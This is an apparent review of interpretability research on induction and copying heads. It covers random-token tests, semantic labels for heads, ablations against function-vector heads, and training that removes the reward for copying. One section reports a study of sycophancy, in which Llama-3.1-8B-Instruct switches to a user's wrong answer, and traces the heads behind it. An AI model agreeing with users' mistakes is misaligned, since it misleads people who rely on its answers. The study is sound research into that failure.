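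This kind of arithmetic can't work for some tasks. For opposites, "possible" minus "impossible" would have to equal "impossible" minus "possible", which is true only if the two words have the same vector. Other failures are harder to explain. The method was less accurate on present participles than on capital cities, although participles seem simpler, and the wrong answer was often one of the words already in the sum.

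The word "subspaces" in the title is somewhat loose, because neither lens strictly removes any information. A single head's OV matrix can use at most 128 of the model's 4,096 dimensions, but the sum over 80 heads uses all of them. When the researchers kept only the 256 strongest directions of each lens, accuracy stayed about the same, so the information needed for these tasks seems to occupy a fairly small part of the residual stream.

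## What a random-token result says about a head on ordinary text

A random-token test shows that a head can copy when a prompt contains nothing else to use. It gives little support for the claim that copying is what the head does on ordinary text, such as novels and conversations, because it removes most of the information that the head might use there.

### Copying as a fallback

On ordinary text, a head may use grammar, subject or rhyme as well as repetition. Only the repetition is left in a random-token prompt, so the head may look like a simple induction head.

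The softmax makes this easy to miss, because a fairly weak cue can take nearly all of a head's attention when it has no competition. Suppose a head gives a position a score of 6 if it follows an earlier copy of the current token, 8 if it fits the meaning of the current passage, and 0 otherwise. If the head can attend to 50 positions, its attention would be:

| Prompt | Position after the literal match | Position that fits the meaning |
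|---|---|---|
| Repeated random tokens | 0.89 | None in the prompt |
| Ordinary text with both | 0.12 | 0.87 |

This head would have a high prefix-matching score, yet on ordinary text it would mostly attend elsewhere. The numbers are invented, and they show only that a head with a high score can do more than copy literally. Another head with the same score might copy literally on every kind of text.

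Some real heads seem to work this way. Olsson and colleagues found heads that passed their random-token tests but also acted as translation heads, a role nobody could have predicted from the random-token scores. When a prompt gave the same sentence in several languages, the attention of these heads followed the corresponding words in the earlier versions, even where the word order differed.

Heads with similar scores can also have different jobs. In GPT-2 small, heads 5.5, 6.9, 9.6 and 9.9 are all in the top 10% for both prefix matching and copying on random tokens. But Kevin Wang and colleagues found in 2022 that in sentences like the one about John and Mary, heads 9.6 and 9.9 are two of the name movers that copy the right name, "Mary". Heads 5.5 and 6.9 act earlier in the circuit and help the model avoid repeating "John". Other heads use the output of 5.5 and 6.9 to direct the name movers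 away from that name.

The scores can also miss heads that depend heavily on context. One way to find such heads is to replace the distant context in a single head's input with unrelated text and measure how much worse the model predicts. In an informal experiment on GPT-2 small, some heads mattered a lot by this measure but had low induction scores. It isn't clear whether these heads perform a kind of induction that random tokens don't trigger or do something else.

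Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, search for context-dependent heads without using random tokens. They average a head's attention from each kind of token to each other kind over a large body of text, and use these averages to predict the head's usual output. A head whose output often departs from the prediction must be responding to something specific to the context. When heads were ranked by this departure, those that earlier studies had linked to learning from the prompt clustered near the top, but so did heads that track position or content. This kind of search can find more kinds of head than a copying test, but it doesn't show what any of them do.

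### Literal and looser matching in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Luger and colleagues examined heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku on ordinary text, using an induction score that averages attention over literal repetitions in a standard dataset. This score measures the same pattern as the prefix-matching score, but in a more natural setting. They found that induction heads in early layers often copy literally, while those in middle layers match more loosely. Some of the looser heads match a word with its translation or its opposite, "aunt" with "uncle", or the first items of two lists. The induction score doesn't measure these looser matches because it counts only repeated tokens.

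One of these heads works on poetry. In one poem, a line ends in "dream" and a later line ends in "gleam", which the tokenizer splits into two tokens. At both tokens of "gleam", the head attends to the line break after "dream". Ordinary induction can't explain this, because "gleam" has not appeared before.

The researchers broke the attention score into pairs of features, as Kamath and colleagues had done for the "Aunt Sally" prompt. In the strongest pair, the feature at "gleam" represented an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the feature at the line break represented a position just after an "ee" sound. In a literal induction head, the corresponding features would be "the current token is X" and "the token after X". The head therefore has the usual induction structure, with a sound in place of a token.

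The head is loose only in its QK circuit. Its OV circuit is much simpler. At the line break, it takes in the line-break feature and writes a feature that promotes another line break, just as a literal induction head would.

A copying score mainly reflects a head's OV circuit. Where the head attends can still depend on sound, meaning or grammar. If we call it "just a copying head" because of its score, we leave out what determines which tokens it copies.

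A second head shows the same division on a harder task. Earlier work at Anthropic had identified it as selecting the answer to a multiple-choice question, but Luger and colleagues found no multiple-choice questions among the passages where it was most active. The head seemed to find, more broadly, the content that the model was about to repeat or refer to. In the examples they checked, its OV circuit always copied content stored at the attended position. On a multiple-choice question, its QK circuit matched features for "about to give an answer" with features for "correct answer". It used different features for classifying sentiment or following a dialogue.

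These features are nearly unrelated in the residual stream, but the head's key weights map them close together, which is evidence that the head treats them as instances of one thing, roughly "the relevant content". The researchers' best guess is that the head has a single general function, though they aren't fully convinced. They examined only a handful of examples in detail and don't yet have a description precise enough to test on every passage.

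A head can have more than one function. One early head that prior work had linked to counting the characters in a line does at least three things. It attends from one line break to a previous one, from the end of a long word to its beginning, and from the last three digits of a year to the "1" before them. Testing only one of these behaviors would have led to a misleading label for the head, even though the result was clear.

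A narrow test can mislead even when it finds a strong effect. In another head, researchers noticed that the head attended from a country's name to cities outside that country. They wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as being in one country, when one of the five was foreign. In 98% of these sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the others. But when they went back to ordinary passages where the head was active, many didn't fit the pattern, and some had nothing to do with places. The 98% result was real but described only part of the head's behaviour, and a high score on random tokens could mislead in the same way.

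### Choosing among several earlier matches

Most random-token tasks also don't require a head to select among many earlier successors of the same token, as ordinary text often does. In a novel, "the" has thousands of earlier occurrences, nearly all followed by different words. A head that attended equally to all of those words would be almost useless, so what a head does on ordinary text depends largely on how it weights them.

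Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, compared induction heads in layer 15 of Qwen2.5-1.5B by giving the model a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* seven times in a row. Head 15.1 attended mostly to the latest repetition and head 15.6 to the first. Heads 15.4 and 15.7 spread their attention over all of them, and 15.7 also attended to the surrounding tokens. These preferences could not have shown up on a sequence repeated only once, because there would have been only one earlier copy.

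The researchers then scrambled the words in the third repetition, so that it no longer helped predict the rest. Heads 15.4 and 15.7 almost stopped attending to it. In a harder version, the prompt mixed three differently scrambled phrases, each repeated three times. Head 15.7 at first spread its attention over all the earlier phrases, but after the third it mostly attended to successors in copies of the current phrase. These observations of attention on a few prompts show that the heads differ, but not how much the differences affect the output.

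A larger follow-up, *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models*, selects induction heads by their attention on repeated random sequences, then tests them on sequences where the correct successor to a token depends on earlier context. For example, "c" might be followed by "a" in one recurring block and by "b" in another. Some of the heads that the random-token screen selected, mostly in later layers, learned to attend to the successor from the matching block, while others, in earlier layers, never did.

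The difference also appeared in ordinary sentences. One prompt mentions San Antonio and the Alamo, then San Francisco and the Golden Gate Bridge, and ends by saying that the Alamo made the writer realise how much they liked "San". Head 19.3 of Qwen2.5-1.5B attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco", while head 2.3 attended about equally to both. The pattern held on average over 16 such sentences, each tested with the two options in both orders.

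Matching nearby words can't fully explain this. A model processes text from left to right, so the position of the first "Antonio" can't contain information about the later "Alamo". The model must either have learned in training that the Alamo is in San Antonio or have carried "Antonio" forward to later positions and used it in the query. Both require much more than matching "San" with "San", even though the head may simply copy "Antonio" once it attends there.

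A head's ability to choose among possible successors can depend on other heads. When the researchers ablated head 13.4, which attends one token back, induction head 14.3 still mostly attended to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current one, but it attended to those from the right block barely more than to the others. If they had tested head 14.3 only on sequences with one possible successor, they might have concluded that it hardly depended on head 13.4.

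It's also easy to read too much into where a head attends. *France or Spain or Germany or France* (Boguraev, Yao and Mahowald, 2026) studied sentences that repeat a word for a reason. "She will go to France or Spain or Germany or France" sounds redundant, unless an earlier sentence says she might study philosophy in France or Spain, or mathematics in Germany or France. After such a sentence, Llama-2-7B usually completed the list with the second "France", and its top nine induction heads attended strongly to the matching "France" in the earlier sentence. The heads didn't attend strongly to the matching "France" when the earlier sentence was only a list of countries that mentioned "France" twice.

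The heads may be matching two tokens, which is a simpler explanation than that they respond to whether the context makes the repetition meaningful. In the first case, "Germany or" comes just before "France" in the earlier sentence and again at the end of the prompt, so a head that matches two tokens would attend to "France" without any information about meaning. The list of countries contains no "or" to match. When the researchers reversed the earlier pair to "France or Germany", the heads attended to "France" much less, which fits the simpler explanation.

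Boguraev and colleagues have separate evidence that the repeated words carry context. They took a model's activations at each "France" and inserted them at an ambiguous "France" in another prompt. This made the model more likely to continue with whichever subject, "for physics" or "for math", went with the original "France". An induction head could use that information to find a match, but this experiment doesn't show that it does.

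### How little attention goes to simple copying

These examples raise the question of how often heads copy at all on ordinary text. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, estimated this in November 2026 by recording all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B on passages from four novels. Each passage was 2,048 tokens long. For every head at each sampled position, Oskin sorted the attention by what it landed on:

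| What the head attends to | Share of attention |
|---|---|
| Token after the last occurrence of the current token | 1.7% |
| The same, matched on a middle-layer state instead of the token | 1.7% |
| An earlier occurrence of the current token | 1.5% |
| The token before that occurrence | 1.0% |
| The current token | 7.2% |
| The previous token | 8.1% |
| Tokens 2 to 64 back | 37.2% |
| Content words 65 or more tokens back | 18.4% |
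| Function words 65 or more tokens back | 17.3% |
| Numbers, quotation marks, sentence starts and similar | 5.8% |

The first four rows, which cover simple copying, add up to only about 6%. These shares exclude start tokens, line breaks and other positions where heads tend to put attention they aren't using. Those positions took about 60% of all attention, so the classic induction target (the first row) received about 0.7% of the total.

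The estimate makes it unlikely that copying describes most of what attention heads do on prose, but copying may still be important. Novels contain much less repetition than code or legal documents, and a small amount of attention can have a large effect on the output. Heads also vary widely around the average. Head 18.0 put about half of its counted attention on tokens that followed a match, while most heads spread theirs over many things.

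Oskin also checked which heads' attention was most useful for predicting the model's next token. The best ones all worked by copying, meaning that the word after the occurrence they attended to was often the word the model predicted next. They were useful because of which occurrence they chose. Oskin selected 16 of these heads on half of the novels and tested them on the other half. Copying from the occurrence they attended to improved a simple word-based predictor's agreement with the model by about 1.6 percentage points. Always copying from the latest occurrence improved it by only 0.6 to 0.7 points, and the best rule that used the text alone improved it by about 1 point.

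One such rule picks the earlier occurrence with the longest run of matching words before it. It picked the same occurrence as the heads about half the time. When the two differed and the heads were right, the words before the occurrence the heads attended to usually had nothing in common with the words before the current position. In one case, the heads helped complete "said the" with "sergeant" by attending to "said my convict to the sergeant", hundreds of tokens earlier. The heads simply copied the word, but the scene or the person seemed to be what linked the two passages.

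Oskin notes that cases where the heads disagree with the longest-match rule will naturally have fewer matching words, so some of the pattern follows from how the cases were selected. Oskin also didn't ablate any heads, so we don't know how much the model's predictions depended on them. Still, the result fits well with what Luger and colleagues found in a different model with a different method. A head can copy a word exactly while using much more than the preceding token to choose it.

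### When a repeated word looks like an opinion

The opposite mistake is to credit a head with a more complex function when it only repeats a word from the prompt. Suppose a prompt mentions Paris and then asks for the capital of France. A head that makes "Paris" a more likely answer may seem to store a fact about France when it is only copying the word from earlier in the prompt.

Chen and colleagues faced this problem when they studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. They used multiple-choice questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered correctly on its own but got wrong when the user added "I believe the answer is (B)". The model's reply began "I believe the answer is (", and they measured which letter it gave next.

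That prompt is an almost perfect induction task, because the same words appear twice and are followed by "B" the first time. A head that copied the letter would make the model agree with the user without carrying any information about opinions.

The researchers patched heads' outputs from the prompt with no opinion into the prompt with one, and measured how far this moved the model back towards its original answer. Ten early heads, which they call opinion heads, had strong effects. On questions where the model had always agreed with the user's mistake, patching the top four reduced agreement to 13.5%. This result alone doesn't show whether the heads carry the user's opinion or only copy a letter.

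The random-token test served as a control. Seven heads scored above the 95th percentile for both prefix matching and copying. None of the ten opinion heads was among them, and all ten had copying scores near zero.

This is good evidence that the opinion heads aren't ordinary induction heads that happen to find a repeated string, but it doesn't prove that they carry an opinion.

The copying score measures only what a head adds directly to the logits. The researchers argue that opinion heads write the user's answer in a form that later layers have to turn into a letter. A head that carried the letter itself, but in a form that later layers had to convert, would also score near zero. So we can't tell from a low copying score whether a head carries the user's answer or the letter itself.

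The control also gives less clear results in other models. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, five of the 20 opinion heads passed the prefix-matching threshold, compared with about one expected by chance. In Gemma-2-9B-it, three of 20 did. None of these heads passed the copying threshold in either model, so the conclusion depends mainly on the copying score, which can miss indirect copying.

A head that does not respond to repetition in random tokens could still copy words in ordinary text if it relies on a cue that random tokens lack. The poetry head in Claude 3.5 Haiku shows that such cues exist.

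In addition to the control, Chen and colleagues ran an experiment in which the user described the wrong answer without using its letter or any of its content words, such as by calling hydrogen "the lightest and most abundant element". Eight of the top ten early heads were the same as before, and the effects of all the early heads were strongly correlated across the two versions (r = 0.86). Literal copying can't explain this, because the prompt no longer linked the opinion to a letter through shared words. It would be hard to get evidence this direct from a random-token test.

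The researchers also tested whether the heads carry the answer itself or a reference to it. They inserted a head's output from one trivia question into the run on an unrelated question. If the head carried the answer in a usable form, this should have made the first question's wrong answer more likely. For opinion heads, the effect was only about a fifth as large as for the later heads that retrieve answers. The researchers conclude that opinion heads mostly carry a reference, something like "the option the user named", which later heads can resolve only in the original prompt.

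Even so, some of these heads may carry any answer stated in the prompt, whoever stated it, and not just an opinion. The researchers also studied the base model, before any training as an assistant, using a bare statement such as "The answer is (B)" that doesn't mention anyone's belief. When both versions received this wording, seven of the base model's ten strongest early heads were also among the assistant version's ten strongest. When the user expressed doubt without suggesting an answer, the top ten shared only four heads with the original set, which also fits this interpretation.

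### What would justify a semantic label

A label such as "opinion head" or "rhyme head" predicts how the head will behave on prompts nobody has tried yet. The best prompts for testing it are those where the label and plain copying make different predictions. For the opinion heads, they could include:

| Statement in the prompt | A head that copies the letter | A head that carries any stated answer | A head that carries the user's opinion |
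|---|---|---|---|
| "I believe the answer is (B)" | Promotes B | Promotes B | Promotes B |
| A description of option B, with no shared words | No effect | Promotes B | Promotes B |
| "My friend thinks it's (B), but I disagree" | Promotes B | Promotes B | Doesn't promote B |
| "The last question's answer was (B)" | Promotes B | Little or no effect | No effect |

Chen and colleagues ran the experiments in the first two rows. The third would test whether the heads distinguish the user's view from someone else's, and the fourth would test whether the letter alone affects them.

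We also need to show that the model uses the head in the way the label implies. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026) sets out a test for four heads in GPT-2 that appear to link verbs to their subjects. The test forces these heads, at the verb, to attend only to the subject or only to another noun in the sentence, and measures how the model's preferred continuation changes. If the label is right, the change should be larger than for four randomly chosen heads, and forcing attention onto the wrong noun should make the model prefer continuations that fit that noun. The second prediction is much more demanding, because general damage to the model is unlikely to produce that preference.

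The right intervention depends on the head. Forcing the poetry head to attend to a different line break would probably change little, because it would copy a line break either way. A better test would break the rhyme, for example by replacing "dream" with "night", and check whether "gleam" still attends to the end of that line. Replacing "dream" with "scheme" would keep the rhyme but change the spelling and meaning. If the head matches sounds, its attention should change with "night" but not with "scheme".

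A head's label should be tested on ordinary text that wasn't used to come up with it. The label should explain most of the cases where the head is active, including the unremarkable ones, and let someone predict the head's attention before looking. Labels can fail this test even for simple behaviours. The head that links the two parts of a year seemed to cover every year from 1000 to 1999, and its features suggested the same. When Luger and colleagues tried each year in turn, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

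## Whether copying heads explain learning from the prompt

The largest claim built on random-token tests is that the heads identified this way produce most in-context learning, a model's use of its prompt to predict better. Olsson and colleagues proposed this in 2022 as a hypothesis about large models and called their evidence preliminary and indirect. They thought literal copying could explain only part of in-context learning, and suggested that similar circuits also find an earlier token that resembles the current one and predict something like what followed it.

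They graded their own evidence by type of model:

| Claim | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLP layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads produce some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads produce most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The causal evidence came largely from small models, where ablating induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models, the evidence was mostly timing. Early in training, every model with more than one layer went through a short phase in which induction heads formed and most of its in-context learning appeared. But anything else the models learned during that phase could also explain the improvement, so the timing doesn't establish that induction heads caused it.

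### Two meanings of in-context learning

Some of the later dispute comes from measuring different things. Olsson and colleagues scored a model by subtracting its loss on the 50th token of a text from its loss on the 500th and averaging over many texts. Loss is the negative log-probability of the correct token, so lower is better. If the average loss falls from 3.0 at the 50th token to 2.6 at the 500th, the score is −0.4. The two positions were somewhat arbitrary, but other choices led to the same conclusions. The score doesn't depend on a choice of tasks, but it doesn't show what the model has learned to do with its context.

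Most other researchers measure few-shot accuracy, how often a model completes a task correctly after seeing a few examples. For example, given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", the model should answer "Cairo". A head that copies tokens can't supply that answer, because "Cairo" isn't in the prompt.

Ordinary documents, however, repeat many names and phrases. In Şahin and colleagues' training text, 31.7% of tokens completed a pair of tokens that had already appeared in the same context. A model could therefore improve a lot on the loss measure just by copying, without getting any better at answering "Cairo".

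In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) recommend calling the loss measure the "token-loss difference" to avoid this confusion. They also reverse the subtraction, so a higher value means more improvement.

### Removing the heads with the highest scores

In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024), Joy Crosbie and Ekaterina Shutova scored the heads of Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B on repeated random tokens. They then replaced the outputs of the top 1% or 3% of heads with their averages over ordinary text and measured few-shot accuracy. As a control, they did the same to random heads from the same layers.

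In one task, the model had to label four letters "Foo" if they alternated, as in "X H X H", and "Bar" if they were random. Another used pairs of words, with one label for a fruit and an animal and the other for a piece of furniture and a profession. A query such as "mango shark" never came with an example that also used "mango", so a head couldn't find the right label just by matching that word. The table gives Llama-3-8B's accuracy after ten examples, where guessing would score about 50%:

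| Task | Full model | Top 1% ablated | Top 3% ablated | Random 3% ablated | Top 3% with induction attention blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating letters | 91.3% | 59.7% | 51.5% | 79.7% | 58.7% |
| Repeated final letter | 91.5% | 67.9% | 52.9% | 84.6% | 58.9% |
| Word pairs | 99.4% | 96.2% | 69.4% | 98.3% | 82.2% |

The last column shows the effect of a more specific intervention, in which Crosbie and Shutova left the heads in place but stopped them from attending to tokens that had followed earlier tokens of the same kind as the current one. For example, when the current token was a fruit, a head could no longer attend to the animals that had come after earlier fruits. This did nearly as much damage on the letter tasks as removing the heads, and somewhat less on word pairs.

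In the letter tasks, attention was blocked only to labels, line breaks and colons. A head that collected information from the labels in some other way would also have stopped working, so this result doesn't prove that the heads found the labels by induction. In InternLM2-20B, blocking the attention hurt performance more than ablating the heads. One possible reason is that a blocked head still attends somewhere and may write misleading information, while an ablated head writes only its average output.

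The researchers also measured how much ten examples improved accuracy over none on standard language tasks. Ablating the top 1% of heads in Llama-3-8B removed 63.8% of this benefit when the task was to tell subjective sentences from objective ones, compared with 11.8% for random heads. When the task was to classify the sentiment of film reviews, the same ablation reduced accuracy with ten examples to below accuracy with none. For hate speech detection, however, ablating the top heads did not reduce the benefit clearly more than ablating random ones.

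Other experiments had similar results. Bajaj and colleagues showed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct examples and then asked it to reproduce lists. The probability that it followed one item with the correct next item was 0.98. Ablating 50 induction heads reduced this to 0.28, while ablating 50 random heads reduced it only to 0.90. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) reports a similar contrast in SpiritLM, a model that processes both speech and text, but tests only zero ablation.

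High-scoring heads clearly matter for some kinds of in-context learning. But in Crosbie and Shutova's classification tasks, the answer was one of a few labels that the examples could already contain, so copying was an obvious way to help. None of these ablations shows whether the heads helped only by matching and copying tokens or also in some other way.

### Heads that belong to both groups

Yin and Steinhardt examined the second possibility in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry information about the task that the examples demonstrate.

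Researchers identified function-vector heads by patching. They averaged a head's output over prompts with correct examples, inserted that average into prompts where they had shuffled the answers among the examples, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

The top 2% of heads by induction score were mostly different from the top 2% by function-vector score. Seven models had no overlap between the two groups, and the other five had 5–15%. But the scores were related. In most models, the top function-vector heads were around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa. Ablating many heads with high induction scores will therefore probably remove some function-vector heads too.

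Yin and Steinhardt therefore ran the ablations twice. The first time, they removed the highest-scoring heads in each group. Removing induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads, but less than removing function-vector heads. The second time, they left in place any induction heads that were also in the top 2% for function vectors, and any function-vector heads that were also in the top 2% for induction.

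This made a large difference. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy about as much as removing random heads, but removing function-vector heads still reduced it considerably. The tests covered 19 tasks, with ten examples per prompt. None of these tasks had been used to choose the function-vector heads.

The token-loss difference gave the opposite ranking. In models above about 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced it more than removing function-vector heads, although the gap narrowed in larger models. Olsson and colleagues could therefore be largely right about the measure they used, even if induction heads contribute little to most few-shot tasks. The few-shot results also depend on model size, since the two groups had similar effects on accuracy in the smallest model.

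This does not prove that induction is unimportant for few-shot tasks, for two reasons. First, the comparison favours function-vector heads, because the researchers chose them for their causal effect on few-shot answers but chose induction heads only by their attention to random tokens. Choosing the induction heads by a patching score would make the comparison fairer. Second, the shared heads were left in place, so the result shows only that the model can do the tasks without the other induction heads. The shared heads might still use induction to find the information they need.

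Yin and Steinhardt also did not test Crosbie and Shutova's two models or letter tasks. Overlap between the groups might explain much of the earlier result, but copying may instead be more useful when the possible answers are arbitrary labels in the prompt.

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same broad pattern in three newer models: an ordinary baseline, one that gained layers during training and one that reused its layers. Ablating function-vector heads did more damage to few-shot performance in all three, while ablating induction heads did more damage to the token-loss difference. But ablating larger shares of the induction heads, excluding those that were also function-vector heads, reduced few-shot performance more in the grown and looped models than in the baseline. How much few-shot learning depends on induction heads may therefore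 vary with how a model is built and trained.

### Do induction heads have to come first?

Induction heads could matter during training even if they contribute little to a finished model. In the Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many heads that ended with high function-vector scores had high induction scores earlier, which then declined. They found no heads that changed in the other direction.

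One proposed explanation is that induction may be a simple first step from which some heads develop a more useful mechanism. Another is that these heads may keep doing induction alongside other things, which lowers their induction scores. The first doesn't explain why some function-vector heads never had high induction scores. The second is hard to reconcile with the damage from removing function-vector heads that have low induction scores.

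To test whether the first step is necessary, researchers need to train a model for which induction is much less useful, because observing training can't show this.

### Training without a reward for copying

Şahin and colleagues did this with the 1-billion-parameter model whose errors didn't count on tokens that completed a repeated pair. They first described this training method, HAPAX, in November 2025, and named it after *hapax legomenon*, a term for a word that occurs only once in a text. If "lamp seven grid oak verb" appears twice, the second "lamp" counts, but the four tokens after it do not. With $\mathcal{U}$ for the positions that count, the loss is

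$$L = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{U}|}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{U}} \log P(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Accuracy on repeated random tokens was 66% lower with HAPAX than with an ordinary model trained on the same text. It was 89% lower with a stricter version that also excluded repeats of merely similar tokens.

Training on fewer tokens doesn't by itself explain the loss of copying. A control run excluded the same number of tokens, chosen at random. After 5,000 steps, the control model repeated random sequences with 93.5% accuracy, almost the same as the ordinary model's 93.7%, while the HAPAX model reached only 13.3%.

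HAPAX also made the model worse at repeating natural text and at tasks where the answer is in the query, such as choosing the first of three words. The HAPAX model did worse on all but one of these tasks that showed a statistically significant difference.

Tasks that require a new answer held up much better. The researchers tested 34 of them with five examples per prompt. Some of these tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one can appear in the examples by chance. They therefore ran a second version in which no example had the same answer as the query:

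| Tasks | Ordinary model | HAPAX | Ordinary model, answer excluded | HAPAX, answer excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic (8) | 28.6% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 31.7% |
| Linguistic (4) | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| Factual knowledge (11) | 18.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Translation (8) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Whole sentences (3) | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |
| All (34) | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |

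The sentence tasks show how much copying can contribute to a few-shot score. The ordinary model was far ahead when the right answer could appear in the examples, but fell behind when the answer was excluded from them.

The safer conclusion from the second version is that the HAPAX model kept its ability to produce new answers, not that it is better at these tasks. If every answer in the examples is wrong for the query, a model that tends to copy will do worse, even if it has learned the task equally well. The accuracies are also low, especially in translation, so the experiment provides little evidence about harder forms of in-context learning that a model of this size can't do.

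### What the missing training signal does to the inference

HAPAX removes training signal for more than copying. A model might predict the second "York" in a text partly because it has learned that "York" often follows "New", but HAPAX still excludes that token from the loss. The stricter version excludes a token if both it and the token before it are similar to an earlier pair (cosine similarity above 0.3), which removes 52.5% of tokens. Şahin and colleagues acknowledge that this may remove useful training signal unrelated to copying, and describe this version as a stress test.

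If an ability survives, the result is more impressive because the model learned it despite losing both signals. If an ability gets worse, we can't tell whether it depended on copying or on the other lost signal. In the standard test, 24 tasks showed a significant difference, and the stricter model beat the ordinary one on only 7 of them. This is weak evidence that the other 17 need induction. The control with random exclusions matched only the milder version and stopped at 5,000 steps.

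Losing some of the training signal could also help the HAPAX model. All of its remaining signal comes from the tokens that still count, compared with about 68% of an ordinary model's signal. Its training therefore puts relatively more weight on predicting tokens that it can't copy, which might explain some of its gains on linguistic tasks.

HAPAX training didn't eliminate induction. One head in the HAPAX model still reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8 during training, compared with 12 of the 128 heads in the ordinary model. Six of the HAPAX model's ten highest-scoring heads lowered the score of the token they attended to, compared with two of the ordinary model's top ten.

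Some prefix matching may not come from training for copying. The researchers took an early layer's output, which contained information about previous tokens, from a partly trained model and inserted it into a model with random weights. The highest prefix-matching score in the untrained model rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The new score is still low, but it suggests that some heads have a slight tendency to match prefixes before training.

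HAPAX is good evidence that few-shot learning can develop without strong copying or the sudden formation of many induction heads. It doesn't show that ordinary models develop this ability the same way, because a model that gets no reward for one method may learn another that an ordinary model would never need.

The experiment bears more directly on the timing evidence from 2022. The ordinary model's token-loss difference improved suddenly in early training, while the HAPAX model's got worse. When Şahin and colleagues measured the difference only on tokens that neither model could predict by copying a repeated pair, the sudden improvement disappeared and the two models were statistically indistinguishable. The improvement that coincided with the formation of induction heads therefore seems to have been mostly in copying.

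### Adding more copying to the training data

Sabry and Belz tried the opposite intervention by adding copy sequences to their models' training data. They inserted copies often at first, then gradually less often until the end of training. They kept the total compute the same, so the copies replaced some natural text. If stronger induction heads improve in-context learning, these models should have done better on few-shot tasks.

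The copies strengthened the signs of induction in the two smaller models, with 0.13 and 0.5 billion parameters, where induction heads appeared two or three layers earlier. But performance changed little. On standard benchmarks, the 0.5-billion-parameter models averaged 23.9 with forward copies and 23.6 without, and the results on simple few-shot tasks were also similar.

At 1 billion parameters, the largest size, the model trained only on natural text did best on the simple tasks. But it also had higher early peaks in induction scores, so the copies had not clearly strengthened induction at this size. The comparison is therefore a poor test of whether stronger induction improves performance.

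Training on copies also left less natural text to learn from, which complicates the results. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error on ordinary text, was worse in every model trained with copies. It rose from 21.8 to 25.8 in the smallest model with forward copies and from 14.1 to 14.9 in the largest. This increase could have hidden a small benefit from better induction.

Sabry and Belz then ablated the top induction heads in each layer and measured the relative change in accuracy on the simple tasks:

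| Model size | Natural text only: induction heads | Natural text only: random heads | Forward copies: induction heads | Forward copies: random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13B | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5B | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1B | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

They conclude that models trained only on natural text depend more on their induction heads, while the added copies create redundant ones. This conclusion is less clear when the results are compared with removing random heads. At 0.5 billion parameters, the gap between removing induction heads and removing random heads was 10.4 percentage points with natural text only and 14.1 with forward copies. The smallest model also improved by 17% after random heads were removed, which suggests a lot of noise.

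The ablations show that induction heads matter more than random heads in all these models. However, Sabry and Belz did not exempt function-vector heads from ablation, so some of the damage could come from heads that are both induction heads and function-vector heads.

### Better copying with fewer heads

A model can also copy well without relying on many induction heads. In *Copy-Paste Language Models* (October 2026), the models with an added copying component had 4 induction heads, against 13 to 15 in ordinary models, yet copied better. The component compares the current position with every earlier one and gives each a weight $\alpha_t(\tau)$. To get the probability of copying a token $v$, it adds up the weights of all the positions where $v$ appears:

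$$P_{\text{copy}}(v) = \sum_{\tau \le t:\; x_\tau = v} \alpha_t(\tau)$$

The model then mixes these probabilities with its usual ones, in a learned proportion that varies by position. The versions with full attention in at least some layers predicted the second copy of a random sequence almost perfectly at every length tested.

The extra component does much of the copying, but a count of attention heads doesn't include it. The number of induction heads therefore depends on how copying is divided among the model's components as well as on how well the model copies. So the small number of induction heads in a HAPAX model could not show by itself that the model copied poorly, and Şahin and colleagues had to measure copying separately.

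These models also did better on the few-shot part of a benchmark for long documents, where the full-attention version's score rose from 20.7 to 28.3. Much of the gain may have come from better training of the whole network rather than from better copying. The models also got better at predicting tokens that they did not copy, and most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers stopped the new component from influencing the training of the other layers.
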